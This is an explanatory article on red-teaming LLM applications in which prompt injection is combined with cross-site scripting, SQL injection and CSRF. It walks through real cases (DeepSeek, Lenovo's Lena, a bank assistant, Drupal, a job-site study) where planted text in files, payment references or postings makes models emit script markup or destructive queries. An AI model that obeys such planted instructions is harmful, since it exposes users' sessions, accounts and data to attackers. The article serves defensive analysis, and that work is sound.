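# Red-teaming LLM applications with prompt injection and classic web vulnerabilities combined

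## How prompt injection meets ordinary web flaws

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the output. Examples include customer-service chatbots, browser assistants that summarise web pages, and coding tools that read whole repositories. Many can also use tools, for example to query a database or fetch a page. These applications can be vulnerable to both prompt injection and classic web flaws. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Classic web flaws, such as cross-site scripting, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery, are long-known mistakes in ordinary software. A hybrid attack combines the two, typically by using text to steer the model into producing output that triggers a web flaw elsewhere in the application. Security teams look for such combinations by red-teaming, which means attacking an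 application themselves in a planned and authorised exercise.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a ranked list of the ten main risks to LLM applications. Prompt injection ranked first in the edition of 4 August 2026, for the third year running, even though relatively few incidents have been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Improper output handling, OWASP's name for passing a model's output to other software without checking it, ranked fifth in the 2025 list and comes last in the rundown of the new list in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) describes the new ranking as expert judgement tested against thousands of real incidents. However, most hybrid attacks need both prompt injection and improper output handling, and separate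 ranks are a poor guide to how often the two occur together.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer has logged in to an online bookshop and asks in its chat window when her order will arrive. Her browser sends the question to the shop's server, where the application puts it into a longer text called the prompt. The prompt also contains the developers' standing instructions, a description of the tools the model may use, and perhaps the earlier part of the conversation. The model receives all of this as one continuous text.

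The model first returns a tool call, a structured request for the application to carry out. The call names the order lookup tool and includes the order number. The model has no connection of its own to the database, so ordinary application code turns the call into a database query and runs it under the application's own account. The database returns a record with a delivery date and perhaps a note from the courier. The application adds the record to the prompt and calls the model again, and the model now writes a sentence for the customer. The application places that sentence in the chat page, and her browser displays it.

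*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes the same arrangement in general terms. The model sits between the page and the services behind it, and it interprets requests, selects tools, fills in their parameters and writes replies.

In the bookshop's normal operation, the customer's and the courier's words sat next to the developers' instructions in the prompt. Parts of the model's output then went into a database query and a web page. Security engineers call a component where untrusted text takes effect a sink. The bookshop has two sinks, the database and the page. If the assistant could also change a delivery address, the code that handles the change would be a third.

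### The attacks, with an example of each

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. A visitor to the bookshop might tell the assistant to drop its role and print the developers' hidden instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the text sits in something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a database record, and the attacker may never use the application. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a browser assistant whose user asks for a summary of a page. Hidden text on the page tells the assistant to extract the user's login cookies, the data a site uses to recognise a logged-in browser. The assistant follows the hidden instruction, and the user loses control of the session.

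In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) define a jailbreak as inducing a model to violate its safety policy, and a prompt injection as causing a model or an application to treat an attacker's content as instructions. The two can overlap. The difference matters for hybrid attacks because an attacker may inject instructions that no safety policy forbids, such as telling the bookshop assistant to look up an order, which is part of its job.

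Cross-site scripting (XSS) lets an attacker's code run in another person's browser as part of a trusted page. Browsers normally keep one site's scripts away from another site's data, but XSS gets round that rule because the script arrives inside the trusted site's own page. In the simplest example, an attacker posts a comment containing a script on a message forum. The forum stores the comment, and the script runs for everybody who opens the thread, commonly to copy their cookies. *CWE-79*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this stored XSS. It also covers reflected XSS, where the server returns the script in its reply to the request that carried it, and DOM-based XSS, where code already running in the browser inserts the script into the page. Stored and reflected XSS have the same consequences.

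According to MITRE, the most effective remedy is output encoding, which converts characters that have a special meaning in HTML into harmless equivalents. The catalogue entry uses the example of the heart emoticon `<3`, whose first character also opens an HTML tag. Stripping out that character may be safer, but it breaks the emoticon. If the application encodes it instead, the browser displays the heart without reading the `<` as the start of a tag.

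SQL injection lets an attacker's input change the commands that an application sends to a database, which are written in a language called SQL. Suppose the bookshop's application pastes whatever a visitor types into the title search box into the text of a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then change the query, for instance to return customer records instead of books.

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. It works because a browser can automatically attach a site's cookies to a request, even one triggered by another page. In the example in MITRE's *CWE-352*, a user logs in to a site that has a profile form and then opens a hostile page, which silently submits the form with the attacker's email address filled in. The site's code checks only that the session is valid, so it updates the profile. A common defence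 is to include an unpredictable token in the site's own forms and require it with each submission, since the hostile page cannot read the token. But an attacker who has also found an XSS flaw on the site can bypass most CSRF defences, which is one reason testers look at web flaws together.

The last term is the confused deputy, a program that an outsider induces to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf. In the original example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission gave the compiler that file's name for its output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* defines the flaw as forwarding a request without preserving its origin, so that the program appears to be the source. MITRE counts this among the component weaknesses of CSRF, where the victim's browser is the deputy.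 An LLM application becomes the deputy when an attacker's text leads the model to produce a tool call.

### Why a model cannot separate data from instructions

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 against expecting the same kind of fix to work for prompt injection as for other injection flaws, even though they all look like a failure to keep data apart from instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he calls the comparison dangerous and addresses people with web security experience, who he thinks are especially likely to make it.

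His argument starts with SQL databases, where the engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in queries. Developers can keep the two apart with a parameterised query, in which the application supplies the command with a gap in it and separately supplies the visitor's words as a value for the gap. The engine can never interpret that value as a command, whatever the visitor typed. This fixes the cause of the flaw, so it works even for inputs nobody has thought of yet.

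A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the most likely next one. A developer may label part of the prompt as data, but the label is only more tokens. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV against job requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The developers consider the CV to be data, but nothing inside the model enforces that distinction.

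He therefore argues that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. Researchers train models to prioritize instructions over instruction-like text in the data, mark outside text so that the model can treat it differently, and build detectors for injection attempts. These measures lower the chance of success (lists of forbidden phrases do so least reliably), but they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He instead describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and limit the harm it causes.

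If a model can call a tool, the designer should therefore assume that an attacker who controls the model's input has direct access to the tool, and should work out the worst that could happen. David C also passes on a rule from a public exchange between two developers: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the bookshop, a model reading the courier's note should be able to do no more than the courier could. These safeguards are written in ordinary code and do not depend on how the model interprets anything.

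Singh and colleagues take the position he warns about. They treat prompt injection as a modern form of the classical injection flaws and map it onto XSS and SQL injection, because in each case the system ends up treating data as instructions. They acknowledge that a database or browser executes input according to its syntax, while a model interprets natural language. The two sides therefore agree on how the attack works but disagree about what the comparison is useful for. It does no harm when used to catalogue weaknesses, and MITRE's catalogue now has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. But it is misleading as a guide to repair, because the catalogue's best remedies for the older flaws depend on a boundary between instructions and data that the model lacks.

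CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, puts the boundary back outside the model. It turns the user's request into a plan and runs the plan in a separate interpreter, so that text from outside cannot change the sequence of actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for tool-using agents, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that some indirect leaks remain. The result fits the NCSC argument quite well, because the model is as confusable as before but the surrounding code no longer relies on it.

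### The path of a hybrid attack

The bookshop request followed the route that most hybrid attacks also follow:

untrusted text → model → generated output or tool call → sink → effect

The injected text may come from the user or from something the model reads. The model turns it into a reply, a query, a web address or the arguments of a tool call. Application code then passes this output to a sink, such as a browser that runs scripts or a database that executes queries. If the developers put a proper check in front of the sink, it blocks the attack even when the attacker controls the model's output.

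OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers the second half of this path, where an application passes the model's output to other components. Whoever writes the prompt can influence that output, and so gains indirect access to the components that receive it. The entry lists system shells, browsers, databases, file path construction and email templates as places where this can cause harm. Its first recommendation is to treat the model as any other user and validate what it sends to backend functions as one would validate untrusted user input. The risk is greater when the application gives the model more privileges than its users have, or when it is exposed to indirect injection, because the attacker can then reach into another user's session.

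Whether a piece of text is dangerous therefore depends on the components it later reaches. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Their survey accordingly covers SQL injection only when a model generates the SQL or when untrusted database content becomes part of a prompt.

Sometimes the first stage of an attack doesn't require tricking the model into ignoring its instructions. In one OWASP scenario, an application lets users query a database through a chat window, and a user asks it to delete every table. The model writes the query, as it was designed to, and the application runs it without checking whether the command is destructive.

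An attack can also start with the web flaw. Many assistants store facts and preferences as memories, which the application adds to later prompts. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a CSRF attack on this store. When a logged-in user visits a hostile page, the page makes the browser send a forged request to the assistant's server, which saves the attacker's content as a memory. The model doesn't read this content until days later, when the user asks a related question and the application retrieves the memory. The false content then shapes the answer or the next tool call.

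In classical CSRF, the forged request usually takes effect when the server processes it, but on this reversed path it may have no effect until a later, apparently unrelated session. The planted text also doesn't need to contain an instruction. It can be a fabricated fact, such as a wrong payment address, which a detector that looks for commands in the prompt may well miss. To stop the attack, a developer has to protect both the handler that writes to memory, which should verify that the user meant the request, and the later step where the application presents stored memories to the model as trustworthy.

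### A new threat or an old flaw with a new route?

Researchers disagree about how much of this is new. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, regard hybrids as a major evolution in the threat. Their taxonomy classifies every prompt injection along three independent dimensions. Delivery is either direct or indirect. Modality is the form of the malicious content, which can be multimodal (instructions in images, audio or video), code injection (manipulating a system that writes or runs code) or hybrid (adding a traditional web exploit). The three hybrid types pair prompt injection with XSS, CSRF and SQL injection respectively. Propagation is how the attack persists or spreads. In recursive injection, the model's output contains further prompts that compromise it again, while AI worms copy themselves from one agent to the next. Because the dimensions are independent, a single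 attack could arrive by email, exploit an XSS flaw and then replicate.

Their main claim about hybrid attacks is that neither web defences nor AI defences can deal with them alone. They argue that web filters examine what users send, but the harmful content in a hybrid attack comes from the model. Because developers have treated the model as trusted, the content passes. This is a plausible account of how a badly designed filter fails.

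In the abstract, McHugh and colleagues make the stronger claim that recent benchmarks show web application firewalls (filters that inspect traffic to a site), XSS filters and CSRF tokens "fail against AI-enhanced attacks". The body of the paper reports no such benchmark or any other test of these defenses. It discusses BIPIA, which measures how readily models obey instructions planted in outside content, and AgentDojo, through the CaMeL result. Both benchmarks test models and agents, not web defenses. McHugh and colleagues also concede that studies of how often hybrid attacks succeed in the wild are limited.

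Their leading XSS case, a flaw in the chat interface of the Chinese company DeepSeek, counts against the claim. Their diagram of the attack shows the application displaying the model's output "without XSS validation". The application lacked the control, so the attack doesn't show that the control fails when present. They also write that Content Security Policy, the rules a site gives browsers about which scripts may run, lets AI-generated content through as trusted. They cite no source, and OWASP recommends strict Content Security Policies against scripts in model output.

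All three authors give their affiliation as Preamble, a company with a patent on defences against prompt injection, and McHugh and Cefalu are among the patent's named inventors. According to the abstract, Preamble's technologies are evaluated against current threats. The paper describes them and recommends them as a foundation, but gives no test results for them. It also credits Preamble with discovering prompt injection in May 2022, whereas Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian credit Perez and Ribeiro with the first demonstration. The paper has no measurements to support its claim about web controls, and the authors' commercial interest is a reason to want them, though it does not make the claim false.

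Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model carries an attacker's influence to a component that already had a flaw, and "usually does not create the underlying vulnerability itself". Where tools are involved, the model may act as a confused deputy in the process. They cover eight classes of attack and separate documented cases, where earlier studies or public reports describe the exploitation, from scenarios they constructed by analogy.

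| Attack class | Sink | What is wrong at the sink | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Database | Too few limits on the queries a model may write | Documented |
| XSS | Browser page | No encoding or sanitising before display | Documented |
| Template injection | Engine that builds pages from templates | The engine treats model output as template code | Documented |
| Command injection | Tool that runs operating-system commands | Unsafe construction of the command | Documented |
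| Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) | Record lookup | No check that the requester may see the record | Documented |
| CSRF | Handler that writes an assistant's memory | No check that the user intended the request | Constructed |
| XML external entity injection (XXE) | Parser for XML, a structured document format | The parser fetches outside files that a document names | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | Tool that fetches web addresses from the server | No limit on which addresses the tool may contact | Constructed |

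The evidence for the documented cases is uneven in quality. Academic studies cover SQL injection and template injection. The security company Snyk demonstrated command injection, and that flaw has an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. The evidence for XSS is a researcher's write-up of the DeepSeek flaw, and the evidence for IDOR is a tester's blog post about a shop chatbot that gave other customers' contact details to anyone who supplied an order number.

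The constructed classes also rest on different evidence. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested SSRF on a purpose-built application with seven models, but they present XXE only as an untested scenario. For CSRF they draw on published reporting about AI browsers, yet still class the attack as constructed, while McHugh and colleagues cite an exploit of ChatGPT's plugins as a real instance. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use "CSRF" to mean a forged request from the victim's browser, whereas McHugh and colleagues also apply it to cases where a planted instruction induces an agent to act.

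The evidence on XSS favours the view of the model as a carrier. Both papers rely on the DeepSeek case, and in both accounts the last step is a page displaying unchecked output. Encoding that output would have stopped the script, whatever the model had written. The same reasoning applies to the IDOR case, where an ordinary ownership check was missing.

Still, "carrier" can understate the model's role. The command-injection flaw that Snyk found was in a server that coding assistants use to operate cloud services. Such servers often run on a developer's own machine, where outsiders can't reach them. But an attacker who plants text in a file that the assistant later reads needs no network access to the server, because the assistant makes the call. The model thus opens a route to a flaw that already existed. Singh and colleagues stress this in their review of 105 studies. They criticize earlier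 surveys for treating the model as the attacker's final target, and describe it as a conduit that extends the reach of old web threats.

The claim that the flaw always came first is hardest to defend for SQL injection. A parameterised query protects the values in a command whose structure a developer has fixed. When the model writes the whole command, there may be no fixed structure to protect. McHugh and colleagues argue that conventional safeguards don't stop the resulting queries because they are valid SQL and pass through legitimate interfaces. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian largely agree, finding parameterised queries insufficient once the model generates the query's structure. The weakness in such an application is the decision to run whatever the model writes under an account with broad rights, which developers rarely had to consider before models wrote queries for them. Tsigkopoulos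 and Ntantogian nonetheless propose old remedies, including a read-only database account and a list of the tables that queries may touch.

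## Cross-site scripting through model output

When the bookshop's assistant answers a question, the chat page receives the answer as a string. If the page's code inserts the string as text, the browser displays every character, including angle brackets. If it inserts the string as HTML, the browser builds whatever elements the string describes. Some elements carry code, such as a script element, or an image or link with an attribute containing code that runs when the user clicks. If the model's reply contains such an element and the page inserts the reply as HTML, the code runs with the same rights as the shop's own scripts.

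One reason developers choose HTML is that models often format their answers in Markdown, a shorthand for headings, bold type, tables and links. The application converts the Markdown to HTML so that the customer sees a table instead of rows of vertical bars. Some converters let raw HTML through unchanged. Others may still build a dangerous link, because a link can contain code in place of a web address.

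Because the model writes the markup, a filter on the chat input may receive only ordinary sentences. Singh and colleagues still recommend the traditional remedy of neutralising the model's output before it reaches a browser.

### Reflected, stored and DOM-based forms

All three forms of XSS can occur through a model, according to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian. In a reflected attack, the model's reply returns the malicious script to the person whose request produced it. In a stored attack, the script is in a saved reply, such as one in a chat history, support ticket or report, and runs when someone else opens it. In a DOM-based attack, the chat page's own JavaScript inserts the reply into the page unsafely.

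These labels overlap. "Reflected" and "stored" describe when the markup reaches a browser and whose browser it is, while "DOM-based" describes which code contains the flaw. Many chat pages fetch each reply in the background and insert it with their own JavaScript, so a reflected attack may also be DOM-based. The distinction is mainly useful for repair, because a DOM-based flaw needs a change to the code that runs in the browser, while a stored one may need changes to several pages that display the same saved reply.

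### DeepSeek and Lenovo

Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes the best-known early case, from 2024. Rehberger asked DeepSeek's new reasoning model a question about XSS testing, and the chat page ran one of the markup examples in the answer instead of displaying it. So far he had only attacked his own account, so he looked for a way to get someone else's text to the model. DeepSeek let users upload documents for analysis. He put instructions and disguised markup in a text file, and the model restored the markup and returned it as its answer.

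The attack entered through an uploaded file and exploited a flaw in the chat page, so it would have affected a user who uploaded a file from someone else. The script read the token that kept the user logged in, which DeepSeek stored in the browser's local storage, where any script on the page can read it. Rehberger's demonstration only displayed the token on screen, though he notes that sending it elsewhere would have been easy to add. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after he reported it, but he doesn't describe the change.

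Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify this case as reflected XSS. *Hacking AI with Markdown*, by the security group N45HT, later described a related flaw on the same site. The script arrived in a Markdown link and ran only if the user clicked it, so a page can evidently handle one kind of markup correctly and still miss another. DeepSeek responded by sanitising the Markdown.

In the Lenovo case, the markup reached a second person. *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) is Cybernews' report on its own researchers' attack on Lena, a customer-service chatbot that Lenovo built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers used a single prompt of about 400 characters that combined a product question with instructions for formatting the answer. Lena's reply contained markup that made the browser send its cookies to a server the researchers controlled. Lenovo's server then saved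 the reply in the conversation history.

A customer could then ask for a human agent. When the agent opened the saved conversation, the markup ran again, this time in the agent's browser. Cybernews explains that an attacker with the agent's session cookie could log in to the support platform without a password and perhaps read other customers' chats. The researchers do not report doing this. They also suggest that the flaw might have let an attacker run system commands on Lenovo's machines, but they did not try it, and a browser script cannot normally do that. The evidence that support sessions could be stolen is much stronger than the evidence for a wider breach of the network.

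Lena's entry point was the customer's chat box, and the components that failed were the pages that displayed the conversation without neutralising it. Lenovo told Cybernews that it had "implemented corrective actions" but did not name them. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an incident-monitor entry dated 18 August 2025, also records a patch.

### The banking assistant, and attacks that hit only the attacker

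Singh and colleagues illustrate improper output handling with an imagined chatbot on a banking website. The security company Positive Security found a real case in July 2026, when its own business bank introduced an assistant that could read account data and set up payees. *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how a tester asked the assistant to add a payee whose name contained an HTML image element. The page displayed a broken image in place of the name. The tester had a script running within two minutes of first using the chatbot. The bank had some kind of filter, which blocked one familiar form of markup but let a less familiar one through.

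The script could load further code from an outside server and send requests to the bank's systems as the logged-in customer. In the test, it fetched only the customer's email address. Positive Security says only the bank's additional login checks would have stopped an attacker from emptying the account.

But so far the tester had typed the text into his own session, which testers call self-XSS. An attacker who runs a script in their own logged-in browser gains very little, because they can already see that account and make those requests. To harm anyone else, they would have to persuade a victim to paste a strange-looking prompt into the victim's own chat window. The bank at first took this view and described the flaw as "scoped only to your user".

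Positive Security therefore looked for ways to plant the text where another customer's assistant would read it, and found two:

- **An invoice.** The researchers put hidden text in a PDF. When a customer uploaded it and asked the assistant to add the payee, the reply included the markup and the script ran in the customer's session.
- **A payment reference.** This is the short note that accompanies a bank transfer. The researchers sent their own account two transfers of one cent each, with text in the references that the assistant would read whenever the customer asked about recent transactions.

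The payment route is more worrying because the victim does not have to open or upload anything. It also shows how a model can undo an older safeguard. European transfer references allow only 140 characters from a restricted set that excludes the angle brackets HTML needs, so a reference shown on an ordinary web page could contain almost nothing dangerous. The researchers wrote the markup in permitted characters and relied on the model to convert it back to HTML. The bank's database held the attacker's instruction but no HTML, because the model produced the markup afresh in each reply. A scan of stored transactions for markup would therefore have found nothing.

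The demonstration of this second route is somewhat weaker than the headline. Positive Security was testing live banking systems and wanted to avoid sending many suspicious transfers, so in the video the customer's own prompt repeats some of the instructions. The video shows that the assistant could assemble working markup from payment references, but not quite that an innocent question about this month's transactions would have been enough. The researchers state that it could be. The invoice route, by contrast, needed only a normal request.

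The flaw was again in the chat page, and it affected any customer who received a hostile invoice or payment. The researchers reported it on 13 July. The bank acknowledged the report on 15 July and said about two and a half hours later that the problem should now be fixed. In a quick retest, the assistant's replies always seemed to arrive HTML-encoded. This fix did not require making the model resistant to prompt injection.

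A flaw elsewhere in the application can also make a self-XSS serious. In June 2026 the security company Quarkslab described a red-team exercise on a customer's production system, which it reproduced for publication as a fictional medical assistant. At first, the testers could run a script only in their own conversation. Then they found that each conversation had a predictable web address and that the server never checked who was requesting it. They could send the address to another user, whose browser would open the conversation and run the script. When an administrator clicked the link, the testers gained the administrator's session and control of the platform, the only full takeover among the attacks described here.

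CX Today's *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reports that the firm Pen Test Partners found four weaknesses in the train operator Eurostar's chatbot, including self-XSS and a server that did not properly verify conversation and message identifiers. Quarkslab's result makes that combination concerning, but the chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so there was less to steal. A low rating for self-XSS is reasonable only after testers have checked that no file, record, shared link or handover to staff can carry the text to another person.

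### Drupal's advisory

The fourth case comes from the security notices of Drupal, a free system for building websites. Its AI module adds chatbots and other model-based features. Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), published on 2 September under the number SA-CONTRIB-2026-119, reports an XSS flaw in the chatbot. An attacker could plant a prompt injection in the site's own articles and pages. With older agent setups, the module did not sufficiently sanitise the structured results it got back. Anyone who had the chatbot open when it displayed such a result was at risk. Versions 1.3.13 and 1.4.8 fixed the flaw.

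Drupal rated the vulnerability 10 out of 25. An attacker needed broad permissions on the site, only uncommon configurations were vulnerable, and the exploit was theoretical. On its own, the advisory is evidence of a coding mistake rather than of harm. However, Drupal had reported similar mistakes before. In December, Drupal (2025) warned that the AI module did not filter model responses sufficiently, and an attacker could exploit that flaw using content written by ordinary users. Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* advisory of June 2026 concerned previews of model-written HTML and Markdown.

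A July 2026 advisory for a different add-on, the AI SEO/GEO Analyzer, describes the clearest example of stored cross-site scripting. The add-on sends a page and its comments to a model, converts the model's report to HTML and saves it for privileged users to read. According to Drupal (2026), the code "relied on the LLM output being safe". Text planted in the page or its comments could therefore cause a script to run in the browser of a user with far more rights than the attacker.

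On 28 October Drupal published eight advisories for the AI module, which about 27,600 sites use, and five of them concerned XSS. Digital Matters' *Drupal AI Module Advisories* (2026) reports that the most serious flaw, rated 15, was in the module's service for removing XSS from output, which did not check Markdown links properly. An attacker needed no login, and default configurations were vulnerable. The fixes went into versions 1.4.11 and 1.5.2 only, because Drupal no longer supported the 1.3 branch. Sites that had fixed the September flaw by installing 1.3.13 had to change branches eight weeks later.

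### Four defences

OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* warns that no single technique will solve XSS. The four techniques that matter most for model output act at different points.

PortSwigger's *How to prevent XSS* recommends applying output encoding, the remedy that MITRE rates highest, at the point of output. The right encoding depends on where the text will go, which the application only knows when it builds the page. Text between two HTML tags needs one kind of encoding, while text inside a link's address or a piece of JavaScript needs another. Encoding at this point also covers markup that did not exist when the user's text came in, which is usually the case when a model generates the markup.

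However, an application that encodes everything loses the formatting. If the bookshop wants its assistant to show tables and links, it has to let some HTML through, and it then needs a sanitiser, a program that parses the HTML, keeps the elements and attributes on an approved list and removes the rest. The sanitiser should run after the application has converted Markdown to HTML, because a harmful link may not look like HTML until then. Sanitisers are complicated and have flaws of their own. Drupal's October advisory is one example. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation ('Cross-site Scripting')* describes another, a June 2026 notice that DOMPurify, a widely used sanitiser, left executable markup intact under certain conditions. Encoding is therefore the safer choice when plain text is enough.

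Cookie restrictions limit what a running script can steal. If a site marks its session cookie as HttpOnly, the browser still sends the cookie with each request but does not let scripts read it, so the attacker can't copy the session to another machine. But the script can still act inside the victim's open page, and HttpOnly doesn't protect tokens that the site keeps in local storage.

The Content Security Policy (CSP) that a site sends with each page lists where the page may load scripts, images and other material from, and which servers it may contact. A policy that restricts scripts also makes the browser refuse inline code, meaning code written directly into the page, including in the attributes of images and links. A developer who needs an inline script can mark it with a nonce, a random value that changes with every page load and also appears in the policy. An attacker cannot predict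 the nonce, so injected text cannot include it. *XSS Prevention Patterns*, a guide for developers, notes that a policy allowing all inline scripts defeats its own purpose because it also allows the attacker's.

The table compares these defences against the published chains. Positive Security retested the bank's encoding, but the other entries are inferences from how each attack worked.

| Case | Encoding or sanitising the reply | HttpOnly session cookie | Strict CSP |
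|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Stops the script | No help, as the token was in local storage | Stops the inline script |
| Lenovo | Stops the script for customer and agent | Protects the cookie, but the script still runs | Stops the inline code |
| Banking assistant | Stops the script (the bank's fix) | Little help, as the script acted within the open session | Stops the inline code and the outside script |
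| Drupal, September 2026 | Stops the script | Depends on what the script does | Likely to stop inline code |
| Quarkslab's exercise | Stops the script | Prevents theft of the administrator's cookie | Stops the inline script |

Encoding or sanitising model output is the only defence that would have stopped every attack chain at the page. Quarkslab likewise told its customer that properly validating and encoding every model response was the single most important fix, and treated CSP and adding the missing ownership check as standard hardening. Without that check, other users could still have read private medical conversations after the script was removed.

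### Does content security policy fail against AI output?

The banking case supports McHugh and colleagues' point about input filters. The bank's filter missed some markup in the prompt, and the character limits on payment references did not help once a model could reconstruct what they excluded.

CSP has no category for AI-generated content, contrary to the claim that CSP filters "whitelist AI-generated content as trusted." A browser enforcing the policy checks where a script comes from, whether it is inline and whether it has a valid nonce. It has no information about who or what wrote the markup, so it treats an inline script from a model the same as one from a forum comment.

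The published cases don't support the claim either. McHugh and colleagues rely on the DeepSeek case, but Rehberger's report on it never mentions CSP. Positive Security states that the bank had no policy to prevent any step of the attack. Quarkslab attributes its script injection partly to the lack of a proper policy, and Cybernews recommends a strict one to companies that run chatbots. A strict policy did not fail in any of these cases. That doesn't prove that strict policies work, because researchers mostly write up attacks that succeeded. A direct test would display the same generated markup with and without a strict policy, but none of these reports includes such a test.

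A site's Content Security Policy can allow scripts written by a model to run. A developer may allow inline scripts across the whole site, perhaps because older parts of it need them, and the browser will then run the model's inline scripts too. An application could also add a valid nonce to the model's scripts. In both cases, the site itself allows the scripts, and the developer can remove that permission.

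CSP also has limits. Injected text can mislead a reader without any script, for example with a false payment instruction. Images can also leak data. Quarkslab found that the medical assistant would display Markdown images from outside addresses, and that a planted prompt could put a summary of a patient's data in the image's address. The browser then sends the summary when it fetches the image. A policy that covers only scripts would not prevent this, so the site would also have to restrict where images can load from.

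### What testers should observe

A drill for this kind of flaw needs three separate observations for each attempt, so that a tester can score each stage later. The first is whether the model produced markup. The tester should read the raw reply before the page converts it, because the screen may hide the markup. The tester should also make more than one attempt, because a single harmless result could be luck. The bank's assistant sometimes returned the markup already encoded, more often when the markup was complicated.

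Second, the tester checks whether the page ran the markup. The markup may appear as plain text, become a harmless element such as a broken image, or execute. A marker script that only records that it ran can show whether the markup executed, and the browser's console will usually show whether a CSP blocked it. If the model refuses to produce markup, the tester can test the page directly by replacing the model's reply with a fixed one that contains the marker. A page that runs the marker has a flaw even if the current model never triggers it, and the developers may later switch to a model that does.

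The third question is whose session the script ran in. Testers need separate accounts for the attacker, an ordinary user and a member of staff, and they should open the same reply everywhere the application displays it, including saved histories, reports and the support desk's screens. The bank automatically forwarded one of Positive Security's test conversations to a human agent. The researchers did not test whether the agent's screen would also have run the markup. If it had, the self-XSS could have become an attack on the bank's staff.

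## SQL injection through generated queries

In the bookshop's order lookup, the model supplied only an order number, and the shop's own code supplied the query. Many applications instead use text-to-SQL, in which the model writes the query so that users can ask questions the developers never planned for. This makes the database a sink for whatever the model writes, and the damage depends largely on what the application's database account is allowed to do.

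### From a question to a query

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to databases and other tools. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop which history books cost less than £10.

1. The application fills in a prompt template. The template tells the model to act as a database expert, lists the tables and columns, and sets out four fields: question, query, result and answer. The customer's question goes at the end.
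2. The model writes a query. The library stops it at that point, because otherwise it would go on to invent the result as well.
3. The application runs the query on the database.
4. The application adds the returned rows to the prompt as the result and calls the model again. The model writes the answer.

An attacker can put text in the question the model reads before writing the query, or in the rows the query returns to the model. Those rows may contain text that someone other than the user typed, such as a book review.

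LangChain offered two versions of this design. A SQL chain runs one query per question, so text planted in the rows can change the answer but not the query, which has already run. A SQL agent can run several queries in sequence, so text in the first result can influence the second query.

### What a parameterised query protects

Parameterised queries still prevent SQL injection if the model only supplies values, such as a book title. But a placeholder can't hold a table or column name, or a command such as "delete". A developer who lets outside text choose any of these needs a separate check, such as a list of permitted names.

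A model that writes the whole query could use a placeholder for every value and still write one that returns every customer's address. Nothing in the query's syntax shows that the current customer should not see those rows. The application therefore has to control what a query may do, as well as how it handles values.

### Seven attacks on a job site

Pedro and colleagues released their study in 2023 and published it at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in 2025. They built a small job site with a table of users and a table of job postings, and gave it a LangChain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They let the chatbot's database account read and change everything so that the model would be the only safeguard.

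They selected seven attacks as examples and ran each one 30 times.

| Attack | Where the text entered | Effect | Success, chain | Success, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a table | Chat | Deletes the table of users | 100% | 100% |
| Change a record | Chat | Alters another user's details | 100% | 100% |
| Dump a table | Chat | Reveals all users' details | 100% | 100% |
| Bypass a ban on writing | Chat | Deletes the table of users | 100% | 100% |
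| Bypass a ban on reading | Chat | Reveals another user's details | 100% | 100% |
| Manipulate an answer | Job posting | Tells a later user that there are no jobs | 100% | 60% |
| Trigger a second query | Job posting | Changes another user's email address | Not possible | 100% |

The first three attacks involved no trickery. LangChain's default template did not forbid anything, so a plain request was enough.

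The researchers then added two rules to the template. The first allowed the model only to read data. It stopped a crude attempt to override it, but a more elaborate prompt bypassed it every time. The second gave the model the current user's ID and told it to return only that user's data. When a user asked openly for someone else's email address, the model wrote a query with two contradictory conditions, and the database returned nothing. But the rule failed when the attacker claimed to be the other person. Pedro and colleagues write that they know of no wording for such a prompt that is provably secure against every input.

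In the last two attacks, the attacker put text in a job posting's description and waited for another user to ask about jobs. Answer manipulation was the only attack that sometimes failed, when the agent either left out the planted posting or listed it with the others. The second-query attack was the most serious of the seven. The agent changed a victim's email address, which could let the attacker take over the account, and then answered the original question as usual.

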